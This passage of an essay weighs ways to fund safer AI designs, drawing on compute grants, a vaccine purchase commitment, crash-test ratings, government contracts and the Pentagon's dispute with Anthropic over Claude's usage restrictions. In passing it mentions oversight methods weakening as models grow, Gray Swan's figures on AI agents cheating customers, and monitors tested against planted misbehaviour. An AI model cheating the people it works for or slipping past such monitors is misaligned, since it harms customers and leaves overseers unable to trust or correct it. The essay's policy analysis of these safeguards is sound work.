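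A safer design that gives up capability needs more evidence, because a company would want to know whether the loss grows with model size. Researchers can estimate this by training a series of models of different sizes. Suppose a leading model costs $1 billion to train. A model trained with 1% of that compute would cost $10 million, and a series of smaller ones, each using a tenth of the compute of the one before, would add about $1 million. LawZero's grant could pay for several such series, and perhaps for one that reached 10% of the leading model's compute. Bengio told Wiblin that a leading model would need billions of dollars.

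A series like this provides better evidence about cost than about safety. GPT-6 Astra showed that a method of oversight can weaken as models become more capable, so a design that is easy to monitor at 1% of full size may be harder to monitor at full size. A company could probably tell from small models whether it could afford a design, but it would need a model close to the leading ones to know whether the design was still safer.

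Public funding for computing can pay for the early steps. Canada's programme for smaller companies supports projects with computing costs of C$100,000 to C$5 million over up to three years, according to ISED's *AI Compute Access Fund*. The upper limit would cover about a third of 1% of the $1 billion training run. Applicants also need a plan to sell what they develop, which is awkward for a nonprofit or for a design with no obvious buyers.

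Canada has also set aside C$1 billion for public computing centres, as Torys' *Opportunities with Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy and 2024 Fall Economic Statement* (2024) describes. That is enough for serious experiments, but many researchers will share the machines. To test one safer design near full size, a government would have to reserve much of a centre for a single team for months, leaving less computing time for everyone else.

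### Promising to buy a vaccine

A buyer can also encourage a safer design by promising to pay for it once it exists, an arrangement called an advance market commitment. The main precedent is from 2007, when five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for a vaccine against pneumococcus. This bacterium causes pneumonia and meningitis, and it used to kill hundreds of thousands of young children a year, mostly in poor countries.

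Manufacturers that joined had to supply an agreed number of doses a year for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. In return, the fund paid them another $3.50 on roughly the first fifth of the doses. It divided the money according to how much each firm promised to supply. A firm that promised 30 million doses a year, 15% of the 200 million target, could receive 15% of the fund, or $225 million.

GSK and Pfizer joined in 2010, and the Serum Institute of India later joined with a vaccine at $2 a dose. In a 2020 review, the economists Kremer, Levin and Snyder reported that the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

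People disagree about how much of this the commitment caused. GSK and Pfizer had largely developed their vaccines for rich countries before they joined, so the fund did not cause those inventions. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, argued that the fund overpaid two large companies. Kremer, who had helped develop the idea, and his colleagues replied that the fund was also meant to get firms to build enough factories to supply poor countries. They found that the vaccine spread faster there than one against rotavirus, which had no such commitment. Comparing two vaccines cannot settle the question, but the fund probably did more to increase supply than to encourage invention.

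An AI version would therefore work best for a design that already exists but earns too little. In the earlier example, a company made $30 a month on each user of its main model and would make $20 on each user of a safer one. If a group of hospitals or governments added $10 a month per user, the company would lose nothing when customers switched. For a million users, that would cost $120 million a year.

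Buyers would need a standard precise enough that a company couldn't collect the money by relabeling an ordinary model. Because a model can be out of date in a year, while a vaccine stays useful for ten, the contract should also require performance within, say, 10% of the best model on sale.

### What crash tests did for car safety

Some buyers would pay for safety if they could recognize it. In 1979 the US government began publishing results from crashing new cars into a barrier at 35 miles an hour, 5 miles an hour faster than the legal test. Euro NCAP, a European body, published its first ratings in 1997. Carmakers said no car could earn four stars, but a Volvo did within months. The Rover 100 received one star. Its sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making it by the end of the year.

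Carmakers also learned to pass the tests. An American insurers' institute began testing crashes at the front corner on the driver's side, and some companies strengthened only that side. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating, and only one did well enough to earn the same rating on that side. AI testers would therefore need to change their scenarios often and keep some secret.

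Gray Swan's figures on how often agents cheat are an early rating of this kind. They measure a fault that hurts the customer, but testers could also include harm to other people, as car ratings do. Euro NCAP from the start tested how badly cars injured pedestrians, but it published those results separately and scores stayed low for years. In 2009 it made them part of a car's overall rating, so a carmaker that wanted five stars for its passengers' safety had to protect pedestrians too. An AI rating could combine honest work for the customer with resistance to criminal misuse.

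### What a government contract would have to specify

Governments can create demand through their own purchases. In the mid-1980s, while carmakers were still fighting the airbag rule, the US government ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's airbags for its own fleet. The order guaranteed Ford a sale and gave everyone else evidence of how airbags performed in ordinary driving.

A contract that just asked for "interpretable AI" would achieve little, because nearly any company could claim to offer it. A useful one would have to specify:

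- what officials must be able to see, such as the full written reasoning or the concepts behind each answer, and how long the supplier must keep the records;
- how often a monitor must catch planted misbehaviour, and which independent body runs the test;
- which actions the model cannot take without a person's approval;
- that the supplier must repeat the tests before it updates the model;
- how capable the model must be, so that officials do not quietly go back to an ordinary one.

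The government would also have to accept a higher price or somewhat weaker performance. Otherwise the same companies would win with their ordinary models.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A large buyer can also punish a supplier for restraint. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree, and it refused. In March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the court's opinion.

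The government argued that the military could not rely on a product whose maker might limit how it was used. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington agreed, 2-1. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Henderson dissented, reading the law as not covering a supplier that openly enforces its own restrictions. In August a federal judge in California had ruled against the government in a related case, finding that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticizing it. That ruling is also still in effect.

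On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear it, judging by three earlier cases.

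The Pentagon had a legitimate reason to want a supplier that would not refuse a lawful order in the middle of an operation, but it could have met that need by buying from someone else. It also barred its contractors from using Claude in their work on its systems, so restraint cost Anthropic more than the loss of one customer. Anthropic could afford this because its revenue from other customers was growing quickly. A smaller company that depended on military contracts would probably have given in.

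The Pentagon objected to restrictions that gave Anthropic a say over what the military did. It would have less reason to object to readable reasoning or a more interpretable model, because both would give the buyer more control. Government purchasing is therefore a more promising way to support designs that people can inspect than to support designs that refuse some of the buyer's requests.

### Which money suits which design

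Research funding suits designs that nobody has shown to work at a useful size, such as Scientist AI and OpenAI's sparse models. A promise to buy them would do little yet, because few firms would invest in response while success is so uncertain. Sparse models are also still far too expensive to run.

Purchase commitments make more sense for designs that work but cost more, such as a smaller model that reasons at length so that a monitor can follow its reasoning. A bank or ministry that needs close oversight could pay the extra cost for its own use, while the supplier kept selling its main product to everyone else.

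Neither kind of money helps much when a company fears that rivals will overtake its main product. If OpenAI lost 5% of its roughly $50 billion in yearly sales by offering a more readable version of its best model, a funder would have to pay $2.5 billion a year to cover the loss. That is more each year than the whole vaccine fund. The funder would have to pay again for the next model, unless a law or an agreement held OpenAI's rivals to the same standard.
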